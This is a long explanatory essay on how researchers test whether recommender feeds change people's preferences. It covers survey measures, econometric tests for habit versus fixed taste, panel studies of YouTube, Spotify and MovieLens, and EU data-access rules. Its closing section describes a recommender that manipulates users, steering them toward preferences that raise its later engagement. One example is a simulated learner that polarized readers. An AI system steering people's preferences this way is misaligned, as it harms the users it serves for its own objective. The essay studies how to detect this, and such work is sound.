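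Surveys measure policy priorities by asking people which problems matter most or which the government should tackle first. Priorities differ from policy positions, since a voter can move immigration from fifth place to first without changing her mind about how much of it there should be. Ranking forces people to trade issues against one another, whereas separate ratings of importance can all rise together. Priorities also respond quickly to events, so they are as sensitive to the news itself as to a feed's selection of it.

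### Questions in the feed and the Neely index

People forget what their feed was like, so some researchers put survey questions in the feed itself. Each week, Stray and colleagues inserted one question, chosen at random from five, among the posts in participants' feeds. One question asked whether reading the platform that day had made them feel angry, sad or disgusted. Another used a feeling thermometer to measure how warmly they felt toward the other political party. The researchers found no statistically significant effects in the answers, possibly because few people responded. A single question also gives a noisier measure than an index of several.

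The Neely Center's *Social Media Index* (2023) asks about experience over a longer period. It follows a nationally representative panel of American adults, 1,965 of them in its 2023 description. For each service they use, panel members say whether, in the past four weeks, they have:

- experienced something that affected them negatively
- seen content they consider bad for the world
- felt a meaningful connection with others
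- learned something useful or important

In the survey wave that ended in January 2025, 33% of X users and 25% of Facebook users reported seeing content they considered bad for the world (Motyl, *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years*). These answers describe what people saw and how they reacted to it, so a change in ranking can shift them overnight even if users' tastes stay the same. The answers can also change independently of attitudes. Stray and colleagues asked a version of the Neely questions and found that their new rankings made reported experiences slightly worse (by 0.038 SD) while reducing polarization.

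### How answers go wrong

People sometimes give the answer they think is wanted. Asking how much someone would "ideally" like to read an article can encourage a respectable answer. Survey designers have long tried to avoid this by asking indirectly, and participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe often got quite different results when they asked whether a post would anger other people rather than whether it angered the respondent. A company can also choose wording that suits it. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company adopted the question "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. In an experiment, a tendency to give respectable answers does little harm if it is equally strong in both groups, but it becomes a problem when people can tell which ranking they have and guess what the researchers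 hope to find.

A change in how people use a scale can look like a change in taste. Suppose a listener gives a decent piano trio 70 out of 100 in January. By December she has heard some superb ones, keeps the high scores for those, and gives the same trio 60, though she enjoys it as much as ever. Asking her to choose between the trio and a familiar pop song avoids the scale. Her ratings of music that neither ranking affected can also help, provided she has become stricter about all music and not only jazz. Workshop participants found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales, which leaves little room to record an increase. YouTube has used a scale in which four of the five options are favourable, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding". Displayed ratings can pull people's own ratings towards them, so researchers should hide them.

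Random noise hides small effects, though it doesn't favour either group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* SDs at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment with one measurement per person needs about 16/*d*² people in each group. That is 400 for an effect of 0.2 SD but 6,400 for 0.05 SD. Suppose true jazz ratings have an SD of 15 points and a ranking raises them by 3 points, or 0.2 SD. If careless answering adds noise with an SD of 20, the recorded ratings have an SD of 25, the effect shrinks to 0.12 SD, and each group needs about 1,100 people. Averaging several questions helps, as does comparing people with their own earlier answers. Despite its enormous samples, Facebook concluded in an internal document that measures of sentiment were "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

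Participants often drop out of long studies. Of the 16,823 people who completed the first survey for Stray and colleagues, 5,700 answered the one before the 2024 election and 3,739 answered the one in January 2025. The researchers analysed the 9,386 who had kept the extension for at least a week, and found that those given new rankings were about as likely to answer a later survey as the control group. This is reassuring, but different kinds of people could still have left each group. If the strongest partisans left one group and the mildest left the other, the groups' average answers would diverge even if nobody's views had changed. Stray and colleagues found that traits such as party, income and initial polarization did not predict dropout differently in the two groups, but they could not check traits that the survey didn't record.

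Some outcomes may be too settled to change during a study. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically shift broad measures, such as well-being and polarization, by less than 0.05 SD after one to six months. Answers to narrower questions change more readily. When Instagram hid the number of likes, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, while general well-being did not change. People form their feelings about parties over decades, so a null result on a feeling thermometer after six weeks is weak evidence about whether the same feed changed anyone's taste in comedians.

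### Why before and after is not enough

In the Neely survey wave around the 2024 election, X had a 9.1% increase in users who said they had learned something useful or important there. Improved ranking might explain the increase. Motyl points to the election, which gave people who look for politics on X more to learn about. X also lost over a quarter of its American adult users between early 2023 and early 2025, and those who stayed may always have found it more useful than those who left. Surveying the same people over time would remove the effect of this change in membership, but not the effect of the election.

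Researchers can separate a ranking's effect from the effects of outside events and survey practice by randomly assigning some users to a comparison group and continuing to survey everyone. Suppose average jazz ratings rise from 50 to 56 under a service's usual ranking, and from 50 to 54 under one with less jazz. A hit film about a trumpeter, or practice at answering the survey, could have caused the 4-point rise that both groups share. The estimated effect of the ranking is the remaining 2 points. This subtraction does not remove measurement errors that the ranking itself causes. For example, if only the listeners who heard more jazz began rating it more strictly, the 2 points would understate the change in their taste.

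### Whether the change is welcome

Suppose the survey correctly shows that the ranking made a listener like jazz more. Ashton and Franklin argue that causal analysis still can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. That requires knowing her meta-preferences, which are her preferences about her own preferences. They call something a person likes but wishes she didn't a guilty pleasure, and something she is glad to like a righteous pleasure. Two listeners could play the same tracks equally often, one with guilt and the other with satisfaction.

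Behaviour carries some information about what people would ideally want. In the main experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, the models used people's responses to other articles, including which ones they were inclined to save for later, to predict what they would ideally want to read. The models could do this only because 898 people had already stated their ideals. Behaviour can therefore substitute for the survey question once researchers have asked it often enough to learn how behaviour relates to stated ideals.

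Researchers could ask a listener whether she would like to enjoy jazz more, or whether she is glad that she now does, and how she feels about the way the change happened. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a service that could predict such changes should ask users first, much as viewers get a warning from a film's classification before they watch. The service could also show users the preferences it has inferred, so that they could correct mistakes, such as a wrong inference that they like 1970s musicals.

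Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender might change meta-preferences too, and so obtain consent for its other effects on preferences. They regard meta-preferences as more stable than ordinary ones. A nearby fast-food restaurant, for example, may change what a person wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. But an event such as a chronic illness can change even meta-preferences, and Ashton and Franklin say nobody knows how easily a recommender could. A person asked for her approval in January has hardly heard any jazz, and by December the ranking may have taught her to approve. If researchers assigned rankings to users at random, they could at least find out whether approval differs between the rankings. If it does, they would still have to decide whose approval should count, which more survey answers can't settle.

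## Statistical separation of habit from lasting differences in taste

Without ratings, researchers must rely on people's choices alone. In records of employment and grocery purchases, people who made a choice last time are more likely to make it again, and economists have developed several ways to test whether making it once changed them.

### Three sources of persistence

Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, explained the possibilities with urns. Each person draws a ball from her own urn every year, and works that year if the ball is red. Keane (2013), in *Panel Data Discrete Choice Models of Consumer Demand*, draws on Heckman's work to list three sources of persistence, which in terms of the urns are:

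- Lasting differences between people. Some urns hold more red balls than others, and their contents never change. Where the data do not record what sets people apart, economists call this unobserved heterogeneity.
- Correlated shocks. After each draw, someone swaps a few balls at random, whatever colour came out. An urn therefore resembles its recent self more than its distant past.
- State dependence. Each red draw adds more red balls, so working this year makes work next year more likely.

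State dependence is an effect of past choices on present ones, but lasting differences in taste can produce a very similar pattern without any such effect. Suppose half the listeners on a service pick genre A 90% of the time, the other half pick it 10% of the time, and past picks have no effect on anyone. Of every 100 picks of A, 90 come from the first group and 10 from the second. The next pick is A again in 81 of the 90 cases and in 1 of the 10, so 82% of picks of A are followed by another A. By the same arithmetic, only 18% of picks of B are followed by an A. An analyst who assumed the listeners were alike would wrongly conclude that picking A raises the chance of picking it again by 64 percentage points.

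Heckman found a large error of this kind using survey data on married American women. About 80% of those aged 45 to 59 had worked in all three years he examined or in none of them. The coefficient for the effect of recent work on current work was 1.46 when his model ignored lasting influences that the survey had not recorded, and 0.136 when it allowed for them.

Studies of shopping usually describe a person's choice with an equation like this:

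appeal of *j* = *a*ⱼ + *b* × (price of *j*) + *c* × (1 if *j* was her last pick, 0 if not) + *ε*ⱼ

A user picks the option that appeals to her most. Her lasting taste for option *j* is *a*ⱼ, which differs from person to person, and *ε*ⱼ is a temporary shock, which may carry over from one occasion to the next. The parameter *c* measures state dependence. It is hard to estimate because differences in taste and shocks that carry over can be mistaken for state dependence.

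### A test based on order

If a listener's chance of picking A over B is fixed at *p*, the order of her picks doesn't affect their probability. BBAA, BABA and every other arrangement of two As and two Bs each have probability *p*²(1 − *p*)². If each pick instead makes a repeat more likely, runs such as BBAA become more common than alternations such as BABA.

The comparison can also measure the effect of habit. Suppose habit makes the odds of picking A three times as high after an A as after a B. For each of four listeners whose first pick was B, the table gives the probability that the next three picks complete each sequence.

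| Listener | Chance of A after B | Chance of A after A | BBAA | BABA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No habit, prefers A | 90% | 90% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| No habit, prefers B | 10% | 10% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Habit, no strong preference | 50% | 75% | 18.75% | 6.25% |
| Habit, prefers B | 10% | 25% | 2.25% | 0.75% |

The two listeners with a habit have very different tastes, but both produce BBAA three times as often as BABA. An analyst who counts the two sequences across a whole population will therefore find a ratio of about three, whatever the mix of tastes. *Binary choice logit models with general fixed effects* (2025) traces this method to Cox in 1958 and Chamberlain in 1978, and notes that it needs no assumption about how people's tastes relate to their first recorded choice. *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models* (2026) extends the idea to choices among many options.

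The test can miss state dependence because it detects habits only if recent choices matter more than older ones. It would find no state dependence in either of the two towns described earlier, because in the town where picks changed people, old picks counted as much as recent ones.

It can also indicate habit where there is none, because correlated shocks produce runs too. A listener who is in the mood for jazz all week will play it several times in a row even if no play affects the next. Heckman's tables for women aged 30 to 44 cover two three-year periods. Among the women who worked in exactly two years of a period, 32 worked in the first two, 39 in the last two, and only 13 in the first and third. If each woman's probability of working had stayed fixed, the three counts should have been about equal. Yet Heckman's full model, which also accounted for factors such as children and family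 income, gave no evidence that recent work affected these women's current employment. In the model, the persistence came from unrecorded influences that faded over time.

No test can separate habit from lasting differences in taste without assumptions. Keane cites Chamberlain's result that an analyst who can sort people into types as finely as she likes can always explain the data without state dependence. This does not trouble Keane, because inferences in economics and the natural sciences always depend on some assumptions. In a dispute about recommenders, though, a finding of habit is only as credible as the assumptions about tastes and shocks behind it.

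### Where the record begins

Counting matched sequences uses only part of the data, so many researchers instead jointly estimate how strong habits are and how tastes vary across the population. They then have to decide what state each person was in when the record began, which is called the initial-conditions problem. A shopper's first recorded purchase follows years of unrecorded purchases, which already reflected her taste.

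Of the two listeners in the table who have a habit, the one with no strong preference will, over the long run, have A as her last pick two-thirds of the time, and the one who prefers B only about 12% of the time. An analyst who treats their starting states as unrelated to their tastes will attribute to habit some of what taste produced. An analyst who assumes that neither has any habit at the start will make the opposite mistake.

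Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, simulated both shortcuts and found substantial bias even in records longer than researchers normally have. Their correction assumes that people's choices had settled into a long-run pattern before the record began. They start with a provisional estimate of each person's taste, calculate long-run probabilities like the two-thirds and 12% above, draw a starting state from them, re-estimate the tastes and repeat. In two sets of margarine purchases, covering two and a half years and six years, the corrected estimate lay between the two shortcut estimates, which differed from it by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

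The assumption that choices follow a settled pattern fits margarine purchases better than streaming, where the catalogue changes every week and many subscribers are new. A streaming service has each subscriber's record from her first day, but not what she listened to before she joined.

### Margarine and orange juice

*State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia* (Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, 2009) is one of the most thorough attempts to explain repeat purchases. The paper analyses AC Nielsen panel data on household shopping in a large Midwestern city between 1993 and 1995. It covers 429 households that bought tub margarine and 355 that bought refrigerated orange juice, with an average of about ten purchases per household in each category.

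Dubé and colleagues worried mainly that earlier studies had assumed tastes follow a bell curve. A single bell curve can't represent a population like the one in the sorting example, where half love a brand and half avoid it, so the model may treat the leftover repetition as habit. They combined five bell curves, which together can take almost any shape. The estimated tastes for Shedd's, a margarine brand, had two humps, one for households that strongly preferred it and one for households that thought it about as good as the alternatives. Even with this flexibility, adding *c* to the model improved the fit considerably.

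They then shuffled each household's shopping trips into a random order and estimated the model again. Shuffling preserves how often a household buys each brand but destroys any link between one purchase and the next. The model with *c* fitted the shuffled data about as well as a model without *c* fitted the real data. If *c* had been standing in for badly modelled tastes, it would have improved the fit just as much with the shuffled data.

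Shuffling can't rule out correlated shocks, because it also destroys the links between them. To address these shocks, Dubé and colleagues used temporary price cuts. A household that normally buys Tropicana may switch to Minute Maid when it is on sale. If the household keeps buying Minute Maid after the price returns to normal, the earlier purchase is a likely reason. Nearly 60% of purchases of juices other than a household's favourite took place during a temporary price cut. After buying Minute Maid on sale, households bought it again 74% of the time, although it accounted for only 43% of purchases overall. Sorting could explain some of this gap, since households that respond to a Minute Maid sale probably like the brand more than most households do. It is more informative to compare the model's estimates of habit after sale and full-price purchases. A shop does not time its sales to one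 household's passing mood, so if moods caused the persistence, a switch prompted by a sale should not last. The estimated habit was almost the same after both kinds of purchase for orange juice, and only slightly weaker after a sale for margarine.

A habit in this sense might still have little to do with liking. Shoppers may buy the same brand because looking for another takes effort. Dubé and colleagues reasoned that a special display in the shop reduces this effort, so if effort explained the habit, a display for a rival brand should weaken it. Displays raised sales of the displayed brands, but the habit was just as strong when a rival brand was on display. This test covered only orange juice, because shops seldom used displays for margarine.

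Shoppers may also stick with a brand because they know what it is like and are unsure about the others. If so, the habit should weaken as they try more brands and have less to learn, but it did not weaken as households gained experience with a brand. Dubé and colleagues concluded that buying a brand makes it more attractive next time. For the median household, the extra attraction was worth 28% of the price of margarine and 21% of the price of orange juice. Simonov and colleagues, including all three researchers from the original study, later concluded that it had understated brand loyalty by more than half.

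These products had been on sale for years, so most households had little left to learn about them, but media services constantly offer people things they have never tried. Dubé and colleagues note that new television programmes appear very often, and that a 2002 study by Moshkin and Shachar attributed apparent state dependence in programme viewing to learning. The margarine result is therefore weak evidence that a streaming habit reflects liking rather than familiarity.

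### Changing a person's surroundings

A sale affects one purchase at a time, but a move to another region changes most of what a shopper sees on the shelves. Suppose brand A has 60% of the market in one region and 30% in another, and a family moves from the first to the second. If A's share of their purchases drops to 30% at once, shelves and prices explain the whole regional difference. If it drops only to 42%, the remaining 12 points reflect something the family brought with them. This gap will last if their tastes are fixed, but if it closes over the following years while the shelves stay the same, their choices are responding to experience. The comparison is misleading if people who move already differed from their neighbours, so researchers need to know what they bought before they left.

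In *Do The Effects of Nudges Persist?*, Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues (2026) studied homes after their residents moved out. In 38 experiments, American energy companies had sent randomly chosen households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. The reports stopped when a household moved out, but the companies kept recording the home's energy use. Among nearly 140,000 households that moved, the reports had reduced energy use by 2.1% over the long term, and 52% of that reduction remained after they left. Brandon and colleagues attribute this 52% to equipment such as efficient light bulbs and window seals, and the other 48% to habits, which left with the residents. The split is correct only if the reports did not affect who moved out or who moved in, and if the equipment stayed behind.

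An account on a music service is like the home in this design. It stores the follow list and the recommender state, and a listener who opens a new account leaves both behind. If she keeps picking jazz at the same rate from the same kinds of lists, the old account was not responsible for those picks. But people may open new accounts because they are tired of what the old ones offered, and the service soon starts adapting its recommendations to them again.

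Cable television offers a source of chance exposure that lasts for years. Cable companies give the same news channel different numbers in different towns, and viewers who flick upwards from channel 1 come across low numbers more often. If a channel's number is unrelated to a town's existing politics, researchers can compare towns to measure the effects of extra viewing. Viewing figures alone would not reveal a habit, because a low number still makes the channel easier to find. Researchers need an outcome that the number can't affect directly, such as votes, or viewing among people who have since moved to a town where the channel has a different number.

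### What a recommender breaks

All these designs study people in settings that do not respond to their individual choices. Keane notes that one supermarket shopper's tastes are too small a part of total demand to affect a product's price. Similarly, a channel keeps its number regardless of who watches it. A recommender, by contrast, changes what it shows each user after every choice that user makes.

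This is enough to make the order test fail. Suppose a listener has fixed tastes and no habit, likes A and B equally, and picks each in proportion to its share of the list she is offered. After she picks B, the service offers an even mix, so she picks A 50% of the time. After she picks A, it offers three A tracks for every B track, so she picks A 75% of the time. The third listener in the table has the same probabilities. She will produce BBAA three times as often as BABA, and an analyst who sees only her picks will wrongly conclude that she has a strong habit.

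Heckman's method for testing state dependence assumes that past choices do not affect the unrecorded influences on current choices. If they do, he warned, evidence for or against state dependence is inconclusive. When a log omits what the service offered, the offers are an unrecorded influence that past choices affect.

Keeping the recommendation lists helps, but less than one might expect. Shin's (2025) *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Process and Unobserved Heterogeneity* studies choices that depend on a person's lasting taste, her last choice, and a recorded condition that itself reacts to her earlier choices. Shin does not discuss recommenders, but a list of recommendations fits the description of such a condition. The results depend on what the condition reacts to. If the service takes account only of its last list and the listener's last pick, and always reacts to them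 in the same way, researchers can recover the effect of the last pick from a first pick and three more.

The method again compares BBAA with BABA, but only among listeners who had the same list for all three later picks. In both sequences, the service left the list unchanged once after a pick of B and once after a pick of A. Only the order differs, so the service's reactions are equally likely in both and cancel out. If BBAA is still more common, the list can't be the reason.

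Real recommenders are unlikely to meet these conditions. X's feed, for instance, uses much more of a user's past activity than the last post. A system that uses a longer history may react differently to an A that follows two Bs than to an A that follows one, in which case the reactions no longer cancel. Retraining during the study also changes how the system reacts.

The effect of the list is harder to recover than the effect of the last pick. In the histories that Shin's method matches, picks of A coincide with lists full of A equally often, so comparing those histories can't reveal the list's effect. Shin proves that under this kind of feedback, the effect can't be determined even from a very long record, with two exceptions. The first is when the service reacts to the last pick but ignores its own last list. The second is when the starting list and starting pick are unrelated to the person's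 taste, which is implausible unless the service made the first pick for her.

Bonhomme, Dano and Graham (2023), in *Identification in a Binary Choice Panel Data Model with a Predetermined Covariate*, let the condition depend on a person's entire history in any way. They reach the same negative result for most standard models of choice, but they also calculate the range of effects that fit the data. In their numerical examples, the range was narrow enough to be informative even with two observations per person, and it shrank quickly as they added more. A different kind of feedback could widen it. A service with good exposure records might therefore be able to show that its lists had some minimum effect on choices, even if it could not determine the effect's exact size.

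### Data that would repair the test

Researchers need complete exposure records, and some of the exposure must not depend on a person's history. Price discounts provided such exposure for orange juice. Recommending items at random is the surest way to get it, but a promotion that ignores people's histories can also work if it reaches only some of them.

A chance exposure can also change later recommendations, as the sleep campaign on the Chinese short-video platform did, so researchers need a later occasion when everyone chooses from the same list.

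Suppose a service puts a jazz album on its front page for a week in half of a country's cities, chosen without regard to how much jazz people play there. During that week, 40% of listeners in those cities play some jazz, compared with 10% elsewhere. A month later, the service shows everyone the same 20 tracks in the same order, and 15% of listeners in the promotion cities pick jazz, compared with 12% elsewhere. The promotion raised the share of listeners who played jazz that week by 30 percentage points and the share who picked it a month later by 3 points. If the promotion changed the later choices of only those it persuaded to play jazz, playing it raised their chance of picking jazz later by 3 ÷ 0.30 = 10 percentage points.

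That calculation fails if the banner also affected people who saw it but played nothing, which the mere-exposure effect makes possible. The 10 points could also come from listeners learning about jazz rather than liking it more. A music service could test for learning much as Dubé and colleagues did, by checking whether the effect is smaller among listeners who already knew jazz well.

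## Panels of real users and the dispute over what they show

Few researchers outside the companies have such exposure records. Many instead follow panels, groups of real users whose activity they can observe for weeks or years. Panels capture ordinary use on accounts with long histories, but most omit much of what the recommender offered.

### What a panel records

In a browsing panel, volunteers let a company log the address of each page they open. Because the log covers many sites, a researcher can compare what a volunteer watches on YouTube with what she reads elsewhere. But if YouTube shows her twenty suggestions, the log contains only the one she clicked. Software can save the whole page, and Milli and colleagues used a browser extension to do this with tweets, but volunteers must then share far more private material.

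In data donation, people request a copy of the data a platform keeps on them, as European law entitles them to do, and pass it to researchers. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) describes how researchers surveyed 1,590 people and then invited all of them to donate their TikTok data. Only 430 signed up, and 203 of those never followed through, probably because of worries about privacy. That leaves at most 227 donors, or 14% of those invited, and people willing to share their viewing history may use TikTok differently from people who are not. Linking the data to a survey is still valuable because it adds answers that no log contains. This survey was about addiction, but one that asked donors to rate the same videos at the start and end of a year would test whether their tastes had changed.

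TikTok's viewing history lists only the address of each video and the time the user started it. Since the main feed plays one video at a time, the history is closer to a record of exposure than a YouTube log is. Researchers can also use the gap between start times to estimate how long someone watched each video. But the history doesn't show whether a video came from the feed, a search or a friend. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) reviews earlier TikTok research, some of which combined donated histories with bots, and notes that none of it linked changes in a user over time to the recommendations that user received.

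| Source | What it records | Items shown but not chosen | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing panel | Pages opened, across many sites | Missing | Often phones and apps |
| Donated TikTok history | Videos started, with times | Mostly present, as one video plays at a time | How each video reached the user |
| Public comments | What people wrote, and where | Missing | Everyone who watches without commenting |
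| A company's own logs | Activity on one service | Present if the company keeps them | Other sites, and access for outsiders |

### Access under EU law

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives researchers two ways to get data from services with more than 45 million users in the EU. They can apply to the company for public data, such as posts, or to a national regulator for data that isn't public. The regulator vets the researchers and then requests the data from the company on their behalf.

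Public data is of limited use here because a collection of posts does not show who saw them. The data can also be incomplete. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) cites earlier research indicating that the data companies release through research APIs differs from what ordinary users see. In October 2025, the European Commission announced that neither TikTok nor Meta appeared to be giving researchers adequate access even to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

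The vetted route could give researchers data that panels lack. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of what researchers may request, including each individual's history of exposure and engagement, the data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of companies' own randomized tests. A company cannot automatically refuse a request on commercial grounds.

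Getting platform data through the EU's Digital Services Act has been slow so far. One team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The following February, the regulator replied that the application failed on five of seven points, including independence from commercial interests and data security, according to the team's account in *If at first you don’t succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026). By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). The next day, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that no researcher had yet obtained access. In mid-September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that regulators had still not approved any applications, according to notes by Bruns in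 *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

Approval also depends on the subject. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator that handles most of the large platforms, says in its guidance *Vetted Researcher Data Access* that research must contribute to understanding systemic risks in the EU. A study of elections or children's safety could qualify, but one on whether a feed changes people's taste in jazz might not.

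### Far-right videos on YouTube

The best-known panel study, *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020), tests the claim that YouTube's recommendations radicalize viewers. The data came from a panel of American desktop users maintained by Nielsen, a market-research company, and covered 309,813 people who had visited YouTube between January 2016 and December 2019, with 21.4 million video views. The researchers sorted 974 political channels into six categories: far left, left, centre, right, far right and "anti-woke", their label for channels defined mainly by opposition to progressive politics.

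Only about 0.05% of users in a given month belonged to the group whose political viewing was mostly far-right. The far-right share of all watch time rose from 0.17% in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019, but news as a whole grew from 8% to 11% of watch time, so the far-right share of news rose only from about 2.1% to 2.7%. Anti-woke channels grew much faster, from 0.31% of all watch time to 1.02%.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues reasoned that if the recommender were driving people to far-right videos, they would watch more of this material on YouTube than off it, reach it mostly from other videos, and watch more of it as a session went on. The results mostly pointed the other way:

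- Members of the far-right group were three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right news sites.
- People came to far-right videos from outside websites 41% of the time, from another YouTube video 36%, from YouTube's homepage 8% and from a search 6%.
- In sessions of 20 or more videos, far-right videos were spread almost evenly, with slightly more near the start.

They concluded that the evidence better fits people choosing what they already preferred than a recommender pushing them, though it did not rule out the recommender's influence.

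The figures on how people arrived at videos are the hardest to interpret. YouTube personalizes its homepage, so recommendations may also have prompted some of the visits from there, which would raise the possible total to 44%. Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge that they may have credited an outside website with a video that YouTube suggested if the viewer had several tabs open. But not every move from one video to another follows a recommendation. Comparing categories is more informative. People reached left-leaning videos from another video 40% of the time, so far-right channels did not depend unusually heavily on this route.

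*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, an earlier study by Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), seems to contradict all this. It processed more than 72 million comments and found that users consistently moved from milder channels to more extreme ones. A large share of those commenting on "alt-right" channels had earlier commented on milder ones.

Both findings can be true, because one concerns where the extreme channels' audience came from and the other concerns where the milder channels' audience went. If 100,000 people comment on milder channels, 1,000 of them later comment on extreme ones, and 400 others go directly to the extreme ones, then 71% of the extreme channels' commenters came from milder channels, but only 1% of the milder channels' commenters moved on to extreme ones. In the Nielsen panel, an average of 2% of the anti-woke group moved to the far-right group from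 one month to the next, while 6% of the far-right group moved the other way. The numbers of people moving each way would be equal if the anti-woke group were three times the size of the far-right group. In an average month, about 764,000 Americans watched some anti-woke content and 335,000 watched some far-right content. By this rough measure, the anti-woke group was less than three times as large, so more people moved from the far-right group to the anti-woke group than the reverse.

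The comment data leave out viewers who don't comment. The panel data leave out phones, although about twice as many people visited YouTube on phones as on the devices the panel covers. Neither source shows what YouTube recommended to people whose viewing habits changed or to those whose habits stayed the same.

### Spotify and MovieLens

A company's logs can at least separate what people looked for from what the system chose. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) analyzed about 70 billion plays by over 100 million users in the first 28 days of July 2019. Their main comparisons cover paying subscribers. They called listening "organic" if it came from a search, the user's own collection or another user's playlist, and "programmed" if it came from personalized playlists, radio or playlists made by editors.

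To measure how varied someone's listening was, they placed every song in a 40-dimensional space, in which songs that often share playlists lie close together. A user's score is

score = average over plays of cos(angle between the song and the user's average song)

A higher score means narrower listening. If someone plays two songs equally often and they lie at right angles, each is 45° from the average and the score is 0.71. If the songs are only 20° apart, the score is 0.98.

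The vast majority of users listened more narrowly to programmed music than to music they chose themselves. Between July 2018 and July 2019, users whose listening broadened tended to shift from programmed music towards their own playlists. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether the algorithm caused either pattern.

Comparing the same person's recommended and organic listening removes lasting differences between people, but she may use the two for different purposes. A listener might put on jazz radio while she works and use her own library for everything else. Recommendations can also affect organic listening. If she discovers a piano trio through a recommendation, saves it and plays it from her library, those later plays count as organic. The recommender may therefore have broadened the organic listening that makes its recommendations look narrow by comparison. As for the changes over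 a year, the change in taste could have come before the increase in searching, since someone whose interests are widening has good reason to search more.

Anderson and colleagues also found that users' scores for breadth of listening were stable, and they describe this breadth as an inherent trait. The correlation was 0.72 between adjacent months and 0.56 after a year. If all the variation between adjacent months is noise, correcting for it raises the one-year correlation to about 0.56 ÷ 0.72 = 0.78. Stable scores are not evidence that tastes stay the same, however, since a listener who replaces all her jazz with heavy metal can keep the same score.

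*Exploring the Filter Bubble* (2014), by Nguyen and colleagues, examined MovieLens, a film-rating site run by university researchers. The study compared users who took the site's recommendations with users who ignored them. The films the site recommended became slightly less varied over time, but the range of films people watched narrowed less among those who took the recommendations, and they rated films more highly. In simulations by Aridor and colleagues, users' choices also narrowed most when they had no recommendations. But MovieLens users chose whether to follow the recommendations, and the more adventurous ones may have been readier to do so.

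The two results don't conflict. Anderson and colleagues compared different kinds of listening by the same people, whereas Nguyen and colleagues compared different people over time. Neither study shows what would have happened to the same users under another ranking.

### Did the preferences come first?

The strongest argument that users' existing preferences drive what they watch rests on two findings from the YouTube panel. Users' viewing did not escalate, and it matched their habits elsewhere on the web.

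The session test would detect a recommender that led people a little further with each video in a session, but it could miss one that worked more slowly. Recommender state carries over between sessions, so Monday's viewing can affect the first suggestion on Tuesday. If far-right videos made up 1% of every session one year and 3% of every session the next, their share of viewing would triple with no trend within any session. The test also can't detect a trend in the 80% of sessions that contained a single video. The month-to-month figures are better suited to detecting slow change, and they show most people staying in the same group.

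Fixed tastes would produce stability, but so would a recommender that had already changed people and was now giving them more of the same. YouTube had been recommending videos for years before the panel's records began in 2016. This is the initial-conditions problem again, and here the missing history may explain all of the stability. The objection is fair, but no panel data could contradict the claim that every stable pattern comes from earlier, unrecorded exposure.

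People who begin using a service during the panel can help researchers tell whether preferences came before use of the platform or changed because of it. If those who end up watching far-right channels do so from the first week, their preferences probably came first. If their viewing of these channels starts near the average and rises for a year, while similar people who did not join show no such rise in what they read elsewhere, the platform is a more likely cause. Even then, researchers would need to know what the newcomers saw, because a recommender that gradually found videos to suit a preference they already had would produce the same rise.

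The match with other websites is evidence against the explanation that people watched far-right videos only because YouTube showed them those videos. It is much less useful for distinguishing latent preferences from induced ones, because someone whose taste YouTube had changed would probably look for similar material elsewhere too.

The threefold difference does not show whether people visited far-right sites before or after they watched their first far-right video. Regular visits beforehand would favour existing preferences as the explanation, while visits that began only afterwards would favour an effect of the videos, though the viewer might have found them through a friend rather than the recommender. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that people who watched at least four far-right videos in one session later increased their daily far-right viewing by 31 seconds more than a matched group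 who had never watched more than one in a session (95% confidence interval: about 11 to 50 seconds). They warn against treating this as an effect of the session, which may reflect an interest that was already growing.

Averages can also hide large changes in a few people. If 20 viewers out of 10,000 went from watching no far-right videos to watching an hour of them a day, the average would rise by about 7 seconds a day. In a typical month, the far-right group contained at most about 155 members of the panel. Hosseinmardi and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to the population as a whole. To look for a vulnerable minority, researchers could count the people whose far-right viewing climbs steeply and compare that count with the count for another subject, such as gardening. More steep climbs in far-right viewing would show that something unusual was happening to a few people. If their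 recommendations changed before their choices did, that would suggest the recommender was the cause, while a run of searches beforehand would suggest the change began with the viewers.

### Evidence of manipulation

In November 2026 the European Commission accused TikTok of doing too little to keep its feed from leading people into "rabbit holes", with one video after another on subjects such as self-harm, sadness or body image (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). According to the Commission, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The findings are preliminary, and TikTok called them "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, 2026, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*).

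The accusation could be true even if nobody's preferences changed. A feed that gives a depressed teenager more and more videos about sadness could harm her while responding only to an interest she already had. Showing that a system manipulates people, in the sense of steering them towards preferences that suit its objective, requires different evidence.

One sign would be a recommender that accepts less engagement now to get more later, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated learner did when it polarized readers early. Real logs might show the system repeatedly recommending items it expected users to ignore, to the kinds of users whose engagement later rises as a result. Ordinary exploration looks similar at first, because services also show people items they will probably ignore in order to learn what they like. But a system that is only exploring should stop once it has learned that a user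 isn't interested.

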